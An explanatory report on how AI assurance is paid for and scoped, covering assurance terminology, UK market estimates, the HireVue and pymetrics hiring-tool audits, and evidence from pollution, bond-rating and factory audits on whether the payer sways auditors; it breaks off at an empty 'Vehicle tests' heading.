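# Who Pays for AI Assurance, and How That Shapes Which Risks Get Checked

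## What is AI assurance, and who pays for it?

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or the company that builds or uses it, against stated claims or criteria and reporting the result to people who rely on it. Employers, hospitals and banks buy AI systems that they did not build and often cannot inspect, and the decisions made with those systems affect members of the public. Assurance gives buyers and the public a second opinion on the seller's claims. Company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains already undergo independent checks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than many of these.

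The company under examination, its customer, an insurer, a government or a charity may pay for AI assurance, and some researchers do the work without pay. Whoever pays often picks the assessor and has a say in what the assessor looks at, so the source of the money can affect which risks are examined.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and scores each applicant. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. The company claims that the scores predict job performance and that the software treats men and women alike.

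An evaluation is a test of what the software does, with or without a pass mark. An engineer might run several thousand old applications through it and compare how often it recommends men and women. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

An audit is a structured check against criteria set in advance, and it ends in a stated conclusion. For example, the criterion might be a maximum gap between the selection rates of men and women. The auditor gathers evidence, which may include evaluation results, and concludes whether the software met the criterion. Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that an auditor can check selection rates against a defined tolerance in a named standard, but cannot audit the claim that a system "is fair".

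Certification is a formal statement that a standard is met, usually given as a certificate valid for a set period. The hiring company could seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certifier would look at the company's policies, risk procedures and records. Brown notes that a company can have all of these in order and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

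Accreditation is approval of the certifying body itself by a higher authority, which in Britain is the national accreditation service, UKAS. It is still limited for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions several certifications for competence in AI assurance, but UKAS-accredited organisations had issued none of them.

People in the field use "audit" and "assurance" inconsistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a look back at a system's outcomes after release, often with a punitive purpose. It reserves "assurance" for work that also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more widely, to include a company's records and practices as well as its technology. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum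 (DRCF), which brings several UK regulators together, interviewed assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). The providers said there was no agreed definition of which services count as assurance. Their own services ranged from light advice to a check of a system's full life cycle, so two hiring tools could both be called "audited" after very different amounts of work.

### Who does the checking

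In a first-party check, the company that makes the hiring software tests it. In a second-party check, someone with a direct stake in the software tests it, such as an employer that has its own analysts try it before buying. In a third-party check, an outside organisation that neither makes nor buys the software tests it.

Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between inside checkers, who have a conflict of interest, and outside checkers, who may not get the data they need. The hiring company's own engineers can see which past applications they used to train the model. An outside tester may have only the finished product. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments of AI today rely on public information and publicly available products.

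The term "third-party" also does not specify who pays. An audit firm still counts as a third party when the hiring company selects, instructs and pays it, because the firm is outside the team that built the software. This is the client-pays model, in which the auditee (the company being checked) chooses and pays the organisation that checks it.

### Four roles, and the gap between two of them

Accountants have a standard vocabulary for these relationships in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Brown argues that the AI field should adopt it. Four roles matter most:

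- The responsible party answers for the system. Here it is the hiring software company.
- The engaging party commissions the work. This may be the software company, an employer or a regulator.
- The practitioner carries out the work and signs the conclusion.
- The intended users rely on the report. They might be employers, investors or a regulator.

ISAE 3000 has a fifth role, the measurer or evaluator, who produces the figures. In an attestation engagement, the software company (or a technical firm) measures the selection rates and the practitioner checks that measurement, while in a direct engagement the practitioner does the measuring. The strength of the conclusion also varies. Under reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive opinion, for instance that the software met the criterion, while under limited assurance the practitioner states only that nothing came to light to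 suggest otherwise. An employer who reads "independently assured" on a sales page cannot tell which type of engagement or level of assurance the company bought.

The engaging party and the intended users are often different people, which causes difficulties. If an employer hires a firm to test the software before buying it, the employer both pays for the report and reads it, and wants to hear about faults. If the software company commissions the work, it has a reason to want a report that helps sales. Employers still want to hear about faults, but they did not choose the practitioner or agree the terms. Job applicants are even less involved. A bad score harms them, but they may never learn that an assessment took place.

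The company can also shape the result in several ways without anyone acting dishonestly. Brundage and colleagues write that developers of the most advanced models can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The company and the practitioner usually negotiate the scope, and a practitioner who hopes for repeat business has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

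There is a case for letting the auditee pay, since it has the information and the money and gains commercially from a credible report. Brown adds that accountancy has spent decades developing rules for independence and evidence, and that rebuilding them for AI would waste effort. He thinks the real shortage is of suitable criteria for how AI systems behave. His firm sells this kind of work, but good professional rules can restrain a practitioner even though the client still decides whether to commission the work at all.

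The table shows the usual pattern for each kind of payer, although individual contracts vary.

| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who sets the scope | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | The auditee | The auditee and the assessor, by contract, unless a law sets a minimum | The auditee, which decides what to release unless a law requires publication |
| Customer | The customer | The customer, within the access that the seller allows | The customer, and sometimes the seller |
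| Insurer | The insurer, or the applicant with the insurer's approval | The insurer, around the losses that the policy would cover | The insurer, and often the applicant |
| Government | A public agency, which may use its own staff | The agency, within its legal powers or its agreement with the developer | The agency and usually the developer; the public may get a summary |
| Philanthropy | The funder picks an organisation to support | Mostly the assessor, within the purpose of the grant | Often the public, apart from confidential material |
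| Nobody (unpaid researchers) | The researchers select themselves | The researchers, within what they can reach from outside | Anyone, once the researchers publish |

Further down the table, freedom to choose what to ask and access to the system tend not to go together. Unpaid researchers can ask any question about the hiring software, but they may have no way to see inside it. A large customer can make access a condition of purchase, and providers told the DRCF that they sometimes secure access by writing it into procurement contracts with the outside developer. An insurer's interest is narrower. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that insurance will mainly address legal liability risks and does not suit every category of AI risk.

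### Who does the work

The large accounting firms already have clients and a familiar name. Deloitte, EY and PwC are all developing AI assurance services, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. PwC already checks clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, said the firm was "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance of an AI model. Models change over time, and an audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured failed.

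Specialist consultancies such as BABL AI are mostly small. The DRCF's interviews suggest that a provider's size affects what it sells. Larger providers more often sold a full technical audit, while smaller and less experienced ones often sold a governance audit, which looks at policies and procedures. Many providers also offered to help fix the problems they found. This helps the client, but a firm that later reassesses the system may end up assessing its own work.

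Certification bodies come from product and management standards. The British Standards Institution, for example, offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets using an international standard for measuring bias. Non-profit evaluators such as METR focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also work on these models. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by these two bodies found safety issues that developers addressed before release.

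Neither these groups nor anyone else needs a licence to offer AI audits in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. In response, the government launched a consortium in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to prepare for a profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients.

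### The size of the market

The most detailed official figures come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The department estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Together they employed about 12,572 people on this work and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of a firm's output minus what it buys in. The firms fall into four groups:

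| Type of supplier | Estimated firms | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance among other services | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters, which use AI themselves | 33 | 6% |

The largest group therefore consists of companies that make AI. DSIT attributes this to developers already having the models and knowing how they built them. Participants in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-making developer. The 84 specialists, which are closest to what most people would picture as an auditor, accounted for about £360 million of the total. A year later the government's roadmap still described third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

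These numbers are rough. AI assurance has no industry code in official statistics, so nobody can look up its size. DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated it using economic analysis and interviews with people in the market. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, shows an award of £159,725 to the consultancy for AI assurance research between November 2023 and March 2024. This was very probably the same study, in which case the figures describe the market as it was about three years ago. techUK was still quoting them in June 2026.

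The count is uncertain in other ways too. DSIT could only estimate that between 47% and 69% of suppliers are in London. The roadmap cites both 524 companies and an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without reconciling the two. DSIT also excluded charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services, so much of the philanthropic and unpaid work is missing. And it divided the market by type of supplier, so its figures don't show how much of the £1.01 billion came from auditees, customers or anyone else.

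The forecasts deserve even less weight. Frontier Economics, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, projected £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that the previous five years' growth would continue. Ten months after DSIT published that figure, the roadmap put the potential at £18.8 billion if the country removed barriers to AI adoption.

### Why anyone buys it

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, says demand for independent assurance comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. It also finds that demand is lower than the value of assurance would justify. The British evidence broadly supports this, but suggests that some of these drivers matter more than others.

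Many of the providers who spoke to the DRCF named reputation as their customers' main reason for buying assurance, and DSIT's economic analysis reached the same conclusion. Law was becoming a stronger motive in 2024. Providers pointed to the EU AI Act and to New York's law on bias in automated hiring tools, and they were preparing services for those laws ahead of any British regime. Some warned that standards without enforceable rules turn assurance into a box-ticking exercise. These are sellers' accounts of their customers' motives, and sellers gain when a law requires people to buy. On the buying side, DSIT separately surveyed 1,347 business leaders. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing UK regulations, which suggests that many firms are unsure what the law requires of them.

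Pressure from customers and financiers seems to have grown since then. In June 2026 techUK reported that investors were asking for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers were considering it when deciding on cover, and that procurement teams were starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK did not say how many were doing so, and as a trade association it represents companies that sell assurance tools as well as companies that buy AI.

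The evidence on liability is weaker and consists mostly of argument. Brundage and colleagues reason that because legal standards of care for AI are unsettled, a company that uses AI could later be found negligent, and a credible audit would help it show that it took reasonable care. This gives the employer in the hiring example a motive to ask for an audit even if no statute requires one. The strength of that motive will depend on how courts treat audit reports.

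Buyers who care mainly about reputation have most reason to pay for checks on failures that would become public. A discrimination scandal is an obvious danger for the hiring company. A scoring error that rejects good applicants with unusual careers is much less likely to reach the news, and few of those applicants could trace the rejection to the software. Consumers do little to correct this. DSIT found that the public worries about a limited range of AI risks, so consumers' buying decisions give businesses no clear signal about which other risks matter.

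## How is it decided what an assessment will look at?

A company that buys an assessment must agree with the assessor on what it will cover. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware calls this "scope negotiation". Before the examination, the vendor considers which risks its AI system carries and what it wants to guard against. These choices help determine the criteria the assessor applies.

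Suppose a software company sells energy suppliers a customer-service chatbot that explains bills, changes payment dates and issues small refunds. The company hires an audit firm, pays it directly and wants a report it can show to suppliers.

### From choosing the system to publishing the report

The company and the auditor first choose which system to assess. Only the company knows everything it has built, so the auditor relies on it for a list of systems. The chatbot may exist in a standard version, a voice version for phone lines and several versions adapted for particular suppliers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. They also warn of "configuration drift", in which a company changes the instructions, filters or connected tools around a model, and the system behaves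 differently although the model is the same. An audit can therefore miss customised versions and later updates. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI audits, has entries for the exact version, any exclusions and the changes that would make the result obsolete.

The choice of harms also tends to start with the company, as Supkis Cheek describes. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes a range of assessments, from broad searches for anything that might go wrong to measurements of one harm with a defined metric. Bogen sees a use for both, since open searches can find problems that nobody foresaw, while results against a defined standard are more likely to make a company act. A fixed budget probably pushes contracts towards narrow assessments, because an auditor can price a defined test more easily than an open search. The assessment may then miss harms that the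 company did not think of. The chatbot's mistakes would mostly harm energy customers, who take no part in the negotiation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

The two sides then need criteria for what counts as acceptable. Richard Jackson, who leads EY's work on AI in assurance, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to external frameworks but have to add to them, sometimes with the software developer's help. People will tolerate more error from an AI system that books a holiday than from one that helps with heart surgery. Bogen advises assessors to define the acceptable range before they run a test. A harm that nobody knows how to measure may be left out at this point, and where several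 measures exist, the choice between them can decide the result. In *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (HR Brew, 2022), one interviewee describes a conference session on 26 different definitions of bias in machine learning.

The company also decides how much the auditor can see. It might offer only the chat window, or it might add conversation logs, the chatbot's instructions and the model itself. Without the logs, the auditor cannot see how the chatbot has treated real customers. An auditor who tries to get around a refusal may face legal trouble. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji said that auditors without access to a system's code have risked breaking computer access laws. Frontier model developers control the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them, according to *Key Institutional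 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

Time and money limit how many conversations the auditor can check. Suppose the auditor reads 50 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, because a chatbot with that rate would produce 50 clean conversations about 5% of the time. With 500 clean conversations, the upper limit is about 0.6%, which would still allow some 600 serious errors a month on a service that handles 100,000 conversations a month. Short audits therefore tend to miss rare failures, as well as problems that develop over several months.

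A company may ask to see the draft before the auditor finishes, which can improve the report because the company can spot factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. But Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before public release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving frontier developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions.

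The contract also determines who may publish. The Markup reported in 2021 that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports. Under such an agreement, the company can release the full report, a summary, a single flattering sentence or nothing. Bogen judges an assessment's independence by who controls which systems are included, which questions are allowed and how much is disclosed. A law that requires an audit may fix some of these choices in advance.

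### How much confidence the conclusion carries

The level of assurance is a separate choice from the scope. It determines how much evidence the practitioner gathers before reaching a conclusion.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that reasonable assurance requires enough suitable evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion. Limited assurance relies on lighter procedures, and sometimes on restricted access to evidence. Suppose the criterion is that the chatbot states the correct tariff in at least 98% of its answers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might draw a large sample from the logs, compare each answer with the price list and test how the company updates that list. The auditor could then conclude that the chatbot met the criterion. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview staff, read the company's own test results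 and check a few dozen answers. This would support only the weaker, negatively worded conclusion.

Both conclusions concern tariffs only. A report that gives reasonable assurance on tariffs sounds stronger than one that gives limited assurance on tariffs, privacy and complaints, but the first may be less useful to a supplier deciding whether to buy.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client chooses the tests, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results without giving an opinion. The US accounting firm Sensiba sells this service for AI under an American attestation standard. On its page *AI Accuracy*, Sensiba explains that clients define exactly which aspects of their AI they want tested. The procedures might include recalculating accuracy figures on a sample or inspecting records of bias tests. For the chatbot, the practitioner might report that 188 out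 of 200 answers about tariffs matched the price list, but would not judge whether 94% is good enough or whether tariffs were the right thing to check.

This works well for an expert buyer who helped choose the tests, because the report describes exactly what the practitioner did. Less expert buyers may see an accounting firm's name and assume the firm has approved the product. Sensiba advertises the reports as a way to shorten sales cycles and describes the benefit as "independent assurance", although the practitioner gives no opinion in them.

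### HireVue's audit and its press release

HireVue sells video-interview software to large employers. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

ORCAA's audit, carried out in April and May 2020, covered ready-made assessments that employers used to hire people early in their careers, including from universities. Candidates answered questions on a webcam and played games, and the software scored each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

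Much of ORCAA's audit consisted of interviews with HireVue's own teams, one client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. In its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit also led to at least one improvement. About 5% of videos had contained too little to score, so HireVue sent them to human reviewers. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, changed how it scored them and closed the gap.

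ORCAA stated that its audit of HireVue was not comprehensive. The audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes that a client specifies, such as sales. It tested whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers do the job better. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances on data security and on the progress of the promised fixes. It also wrote that the audited use was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

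In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release that quoted the "work as advertised" conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". Articles in Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review accused the company of mischaracterising the audit, and Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* also concluded that HireVue had misrepresented it. HireVue replied that the press release had specified the scenario and that the full report was public. However, Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers of ORCAA's website to HireVue for the report. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement before opening it, which made the qualifications ORCAA had included in the report harder to get to than the press release.

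HireVue says it did not ask for the narrow scope. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA asked for a single use case to keep the discussion concrete. ORCAA's report partly fits this account, since the firm encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because hard examples are more instructive. Zuloaga added that HireVue did not limit access, and that ORCAA focused on how the algorithm affected people and did not examine the code or training data. O'Neil said she could not comment. Nothing in this evidence suggests that HireVue narrowed the audit to hide a fault. The dispute arose because HireVue wrote the public description of the audit and controlled access to the report.

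HireVue later bought broader checks. According to the company's announcement, DCI Consulting Group began auditing HireVue's algorithms in January 2023 for bias by race, gender and the combination of the two, across several job levels and uses.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics was a startup that screened job applicants with twelve computer games. An employer's best staff played the games, and a model then looked for applicants who played in a similar way. In summer 2020 four computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, audited the system.

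In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain that taking payment from pymetrics would raise doubts about their objectivity. But they feared that working for free would set a precedent that shut out auditors without other funding and exploited graduate students. They settled on a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid in full before it received any findings. The company also covered the computing costs. The contract reserved the team's right to publish. The team's *Algorithm Audits* page includes the contract, budget and work plan, along with Wilson's promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

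The audit concerned the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring. Under this rule, the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least four-fifths as often as the group with the highest. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the process falls short. The auditors asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the rule correctly?
- Did the models use race or gender as an input?
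- Could corrupted or deliberately biased data get past the check?
- Did pymetrics guard against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
- Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the check?

The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the racial and gender categories, both of which came from US regulators. They also agreed not to check combined groups, such as Black men or Asian women. They did not examine whether the games measured ability or predicted job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. The audit also excluded privacy, cybersecurity, customised versions and pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use.

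Within these limits, the auditors examined the software closely. They received the source code and records of seven real client projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random from the previous six months, and the full data for one project. They kept their test methods secret and tried unsuccessfully to trick the software with distorted data. They also found that pymetrics' way of filling in missing data affected demographic groups differently, but this made no substantive difference to the fairness of the models. pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, and it could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say.

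The team's report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the stated limits. At pymetrics' request, the team removed a section on model training from the public version. Four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the audit team states that these four did not write or alter the methods or results.

A pass under these terms is no help to an applicant who plays the games badly but would be good at the job.

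Brookings judged this audit much more thorough than ORCAA's. Both auditors took payment, but Brookings thought it relevant that the academics had other means of support while ORCAA depended directly on its client. That explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of money from differences in training, methods and contract terms. ORCAA's audit was broader in one respect, since its interviews raised concerns about accents, disabilities and candidates who abandon the process, which the pymetrics auditors did not set out to examine. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which runs a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew that the lack of standards meant neither company's report was really an audit.

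### Three honest reports on one chatbot

The invented chatbot could plausibly cause eight harms. Each test costs £15,000, and the company has £45,000, so it can test for three. A typical supplier's questionnaire asks about two of the eight, data leaks and refund fraud. The company chooses to test for these and for insulting replies, because a screenshot of one could spread online. Suppose the chatbot would pass the tests for these three harms but fail on three of the other five, and nobody knows this yet.

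The company could buy any of three reports. In the first, an auditor tests the three chosen harms and gives reasonable assurance that the chatbot met the criteria. In the second, a practitioner carries out agreed-upon procedures on the two harms in the questionnaire. In the third, a policy review, a consultant doesn't test the chatbot but confirms that the company has a written policy and a responsible manager for all eight harms.

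| Plausible harm | Would the chatbot pass a test? | Audit of three harms | Agreed-upon procedures | Policy review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's data | Yes | Criterion met | No leaks in 500 attempts | Policy in place |
| Pays refunds to fraudsters | Yes | Criterion met | No wrong refunds in 300 attempts | Policy in place |
| Insults customers | Yes | Criterion met | Not covered | Policy in place |
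| Gives the wrong tariff | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Policy in place |
| Steers customers to dearer tariffs | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Policy in place |
| Misunderstands customers with weak English | No | Not covered | Not covered | Policy in place |
| Fails to pass emergencies to staff | No | Not covered | Not covered | Policy in place |
| Makes it hard to complain | No | Not covered | Not covered | Policy in place |

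All three reports are accurate. The company's sales team could describe any of them as an independent assessment that found no problems, and a supplier might reasonably read that as a pass. The policy review looks the most complete, even though the consultant never used the chatbot.

If the auditor had drawn the three harms at random, the audit would have found at least one fault about 82% of the time, because only 10 of the 56 ways to choose three harms from eight avoid all three faults. The company avoided them without intending to deceive anyone. It chose the harms that buyers ask about, which are also the ones it had most reason to fix beforehand.

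Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, similarly warns in a Fortune article that customers may take a favourable report on a few risks as approval of the whole system (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the warning fits the HireVue dispute. The *Audit Cards* checklist proposes a full list of exclusions, which would help. If the audit report named the five untested harms, a supplier with vulnerable customers could at least ask about emergencies.

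### Why clients have a say

The client usually knows the system best. The chatbot company knows which features customers use, what they complain about and which version it is about to retire. Without this information, an auditor would spend paid days finding it out. Tailoring an assessment to the system can also lower its cost, because the auditor can skip payment tests on a chatbot that cannot take payments. Desai argues that assurance will leave gaps across the market if it becomes too expensive for smaller developers.

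Voluntary audits also depend on the client's consent. ORCAA pointed out that nobody required HireVue to commission an audit and that most companies do not commission one. O'Neil told The Markup that company lawyers worry that an audit will find a problem they cannot fix and the company will lose "plausible deniability". She said this was the most common reason she did not get a job. Clear limits on scope can make such a company more willing to proceed. Wilson's team obtained pymetrics' source code only after Wilson signed the non-compete agreement, and pymetrics would probably not have handed over the code with no limits on its use.

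These are good reasons to give the client a say, but not control over every step. pymetrics agreed to the product and the fairness rule, but it did not know which tests the auditors would run and could not stop them from publishing. Brookings suggests that auditors examine a random sample of a vendor's models, drawn separately from each type if necessary. A similar approach could work for the chatbot. The company could choose one harm, a second could come from the suppliers' questionnaire, and the auditor could choose the third without telling the company in advance.

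## Does the payer change what an auditor reports?

An auditor who hopes to be rehired has more reason to go easy on a client when a strict report would lose more business, a lenient one is less likely to be discovered, and the consequences of discovery are milder. Most of the evidence on how assessors treat the people who pay them comes from pollution audits, bond ratings, factory inspections and vehicle tests rather than from AI.

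### What a strict report costs the auditor

Suppose an audit firm checks the hiring software every year and makes a £60,000 profit each time. Money that arrives later is worth less today, partly because the client might leave for unrelated reasons, so the firm multiplies each future profit by 0.9 for every year it has to wait. Next year's profit is worth £54,000 today, and the following year's is worth £48,600. If the audits continue indefinitely, the future profits are worth £540,000 today (60,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1).

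This year the auditor finds that the software recommends women slightly less often than the criterion allows. A strict report would state that the software missed the criterion. A softer one might rely on a friendlier sample of applications, or call the gap too small to matter. On money alone, softening pays when:

*fall in the chance of renewal × value of future fees* is greater than *chance of exposure × loss if exposed*

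If a strict report lowers the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, it costs the firm an expected 0.30 × £540,000, or £162,000. If a softened report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm £5 million in legal claims and departing clients, the expected cost of exposure is 0.02 × £5 million, or £100,000. Softening the report would then leave the firm £62,000 better off on average, and it would stay profitable as long as the chance of exposure was below 3.24%.

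These numbers are invented, and many auditors would refuse to soften a finding whatever the sums. But agreeing to a narrower scope is easier on the conscience. Suppose the software rejects good applicants with unusual careers, and the auditor agrees to leave that question out of the audit. Every sentence in the report is then true, and if a newspaper discovers the problem two years later, the auditor can point to the contract. If the chance of a damaging exposure is now 0.2%, its expected cost falls to £10,000.

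| | Soften a finding | Leave the harm out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Future fees protected | £162,000 | £162,000 |
| Expected cost of exposure | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| Net gain to the auditor | £62,000 | £152,000 |
| Fall in renewal chance at which it starts to pay | 18.5 points | 1.9 points |

On these figures, softening a finding would make financial sense for an auditor only if it feared a serious loss of business, but leaving a harm out would make financial sense even to avoid mildly displeasing a client.

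### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An auditor loses nothing by being strict if the client has no say in who audits it next year, and is more likely to be caught misreporting if somebody rechecks the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that introduced both conditions in the Indian state of Gujarat.

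Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat must send the state regulator a yearly audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to recertify every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when the work cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

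The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
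- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

At plants that kept the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new arrangement cut that figure by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

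About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plants had good reason to cut pollution, because the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A bad result in a voluntary AI audit rarely leads to a comparable penalty.

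The design has attracted people who want to reform AI auditing, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, and nearly doubled the fee. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped, though the researchers did not randomise that step separately. Some misreporting also continued under the new arrangement, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still falling just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

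### Bond ratings

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings until July 1974, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

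While S&P charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees, or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain.

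This study isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, because comparing against Moody's ratings accounts for anything else that changed in the bond market. It does not show which agency was right, since S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. The American think tank PPI argues that payment by issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government-sponsored ratings. PPI points out that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often than lower-rated ones even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. But that pattern would also appear if every rating were one notch too generous. An investor choosing between two bonds may need only the ranking, but an employer deciding whether hiring software is good enough needs to know how good it is.

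Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but argues that ending issuer pay would not be enough to make ratings more accurate. Similarly, an AI auditor under no commercial pressure may still lack the skill or time to find a fault.

### Factory audits

Clothing, electronics and toy brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check working hours, safety and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different audits of the same factory.

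When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, so who paid mattered about as much as who was on the team.

An 8% difference is small beside the Gujarat results, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little chance to seek a lenient auditor. Short and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, an employer could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself, even if the hiring software company paid.

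### Vehicle tests

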